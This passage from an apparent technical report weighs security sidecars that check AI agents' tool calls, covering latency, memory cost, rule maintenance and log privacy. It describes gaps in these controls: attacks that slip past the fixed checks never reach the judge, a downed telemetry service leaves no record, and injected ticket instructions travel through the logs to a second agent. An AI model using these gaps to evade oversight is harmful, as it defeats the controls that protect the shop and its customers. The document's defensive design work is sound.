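The upper end of ACF-SDK's typical budget is 8 milliseconds per check, which would add 320 milliseconds to a task with 40 checks. Checks that use only rules can be faster. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, averaged 0.198 milliseconds per decision in nine tests.

Judge models are much slower. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds to review each agent step, and the step itself took 3.75 seconds. In the same test, Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds but gave no reason for its verdict. *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per check. The NOMOS reconstruction of *PolicyGuard* (2026) had a median delay of 7.9 seconds, or 2.6 seconds with a smaller model.

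| Check | One check | 40 checks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentWall*, rules only | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.008 seconds |
| ACF-SDK, design budget | 8 milliseconds | 0.32 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 seconds | 6 seconds |
| *StepGuard* | 0.6 seconds | 24 seconds |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 seconds | 63 seconds |
| *PolicyGuard*, smaller model | 2.6 seconds | 104 seconds |
| *PolicyGuard*, larger model | 7.9 seconds | 316 seconds |

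These tests used different hardware and tasks, and PolicyGuard's figures include the time the tool took to run. But those differences are far too small to explain the gap between rules and judge models.

Measurements on complete tasks show similar overhead. *AgentBouncer* (2026) has a model judge the more critical requests that a coding agent's tools make to the operating system. With fewer than eight of these judgments per task, the average time rose from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost rose by 38%. A rival design, AgentSentinel, made about 64 model calls per task and increased the time by 356%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated robots. Pure rules took almost no time, small single-model guards took less than a second per task, and designs with several model calls took between 7.6 and 22.8 seconds.

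A sidecar can save most of this time by using the judge only for unclear cases. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sent 3.1% of actions to a judge, which took 1.2 seconds per action, and settled the rest with fixed checks. At that rate, checking 40 actions would take about 40 × 0.031 × 1.2 = 1.5 seconds of judging, compared with 48 seconds if the judge reviewed everything. This weakens security, because an attack that the fixed checks wrongly approve never reaches the judge.

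*SARC* (2026) argues against calling a judge model during a task, because the judge adds delay and is as unpredictable as the agent it checks. The paper recommends turning the model's judgement into a fixed rule or classifier beforehand. This works well for checking recipients and amounts but less well for checking the meaning of a reply, where the shop may have to accept a few seconds' delay while a judge model reads the email before it goes out.

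### Memory and processor use

Istio's *Performance and Scalability* gives figures for a widely used service mesh that can run either as sidecars or with one shared proxy on each machine. At 1,000 requests per second, a sidecar used 0.20 of a virtual processor and 60 megabytes of memory. A shared proxy used 0.06 of a processor and 12 megabytes. For 100 agents on five machines, the memory would come to:

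- Sidecars: 100 × 60 = 6,000 megabytes
- Shared proxies: 5 × 12 = 60 megabytes

A sidecar's processor use depends largely on traffic, and an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model sends far fewer than 1,000 requests per second. Giving each agent its own sidecar therefore mainly increases memory use.

The comparison is too favorable to the shared proxy, which encrypts and authenticates connections but doesn't read the requests inside them, so it couldn't check the recipient of an email. Istio uses a second kind of proxy, called a waypoint, for such checks. In the same test, a waypoint used 0.25 of a processor and 60 megabytes of memory. The shop would still save memory, but only because many agents can share one waypoint.

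Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, independently tested four arrangements with mutual TLS on, at 3,200 requests per second. The memory figures are for the client side, with both programs on one machine.

| Mesh | Arrangement | Increase in latency | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istio | Sidecar | 166% | 255 MiB |
| Linkerd | Sidecar | 33% | 62 MiB |
| Cilium | Shared proxy | 99% | 95 MiB |
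| Istio Ambient | Shared proxy | 8% | 26 MiB |

Linkerd's sidecars did better than Cilium's shared proxies on both measures, so overhead doesn't depend only on whether proxies are shared. Bremler Barr and colleagues found that much of Istio's delay came from parsing web requests, which its sidecars did by default. Mostafaei and Van Liempd found that inspecting requests roughly tripled latency in Cilium, and that parsing caused 62% to 77% of the increase. A security sidecar can't skip parsing because it needs to read the tool call's arguments.

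The delay is still small compared with the time a model call takes. *MANATEE* (2026), a platform for testing mobile network software, measured an overhead of 60% to 75% for Istio's sidecars, but this was less than a millisecond.

A local judge model needs far more memory than any proxy. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so agents will normally have to share one. If agents share a proxy, a single compromise can expose all their keys. For agents that handle money, keeping the keys in separate proxies is worth 6 gigabytes of memory.

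### Writing rules and removing exceptions

Mostafaei and Van Liempd tested a train-booking site with 37 services, which needed 126 access policies. They derived the policies from the connections the services made in normal use. This saves work, but it can omit a rare legitimate task, such as an annual stocktake, and would permit anything an attacker did during the observation period. An agent also varies its behaviour more than an ordinary service, so its past traffic is a poorer guide to what it will need.

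Models can reduce the cost of writing rules. In *NOMOS*, a hosted model converted an airline's policy into 15 rules for $1.02, and an automatic check rejected one of them. A person must still work out what the rejected rule was supposed to prevent. Using a hosted model also sends the policy to an outside provider, which a local model avoids.

Every rule needs tests, even one that looks obvious. In one of *AgentWall*'s nine tests, the default policy blocked a command to delete a folder when it should have asked the user. C2SI supplies a command that runs all of ACF-SDK's policy tests. Before loading a new rule, the shop could also run it on last month's tool calls and review every verdict that changes.

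Exceptions are harder to keep under control. Suppose a customer opens a ticket from a work address and asks for the reply to be sent to a personal one. The email rule blocks this, so an employee adds an exception, and nobody removes it after the ticket closes. At two exceptions a week, the shop would have 104 after a year. If each one expired after 30 days, there would be about nine at any time. Each exception should also cover a single ticket and record the employee responsible for it.

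### Private data in the logs

The shop needs a log to investigate attacks and correct false alarms. But if the sidecar logs everything it reads, the log becomes a second copy of the customers' complaints, addresses and order histories, perhaps with weaker access controls than the original database. ACF-SDK's developers list logs among the ways data can leak without passing through a guarded tool.

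The planned telemetry records the hook, verdict, score, warning signals, source, policy version and a trace number, but has no field for the full text. This is a sensible default for approved requests, but an investigator usually needs the text of blocked ones. The shop could keep that text in a separate encrypted store for a few weeks and restrict who can open it. To link events that involve the same customer, the sidecar can log a keyed hash of the email address. An ordinary hash would protect the address less, because anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

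Customer data is hard to delete from a tamper-evident record like Sharif's ledger, because changing an old entry breaks the chain. The sidecar can instead store the text elsewhere and put only a keyed hash of it in the ledger. The shop can then delete the text, and the hash's key if nothing else uses it, without breaking the chain.

ACF-SDK's design lets the sidecar keep making decisions when the telemetry service is down, so an attacker who blocks that service could act without leaving a central record. For refunds and emails to outside addresses, the sidecar should save a local record before it allows the action, and refuse the action if it can't save one.

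The saved text of a blocked ticket can still manipulate an agent that reads it. If the shop has a second agent summarise the day's alerts, the instructions in ticket 4012 will reach that agent through the log. The second agent's input therefore needs the same screening as the first's, and it shouldn't have tools that send email or change the sidecar's rules.
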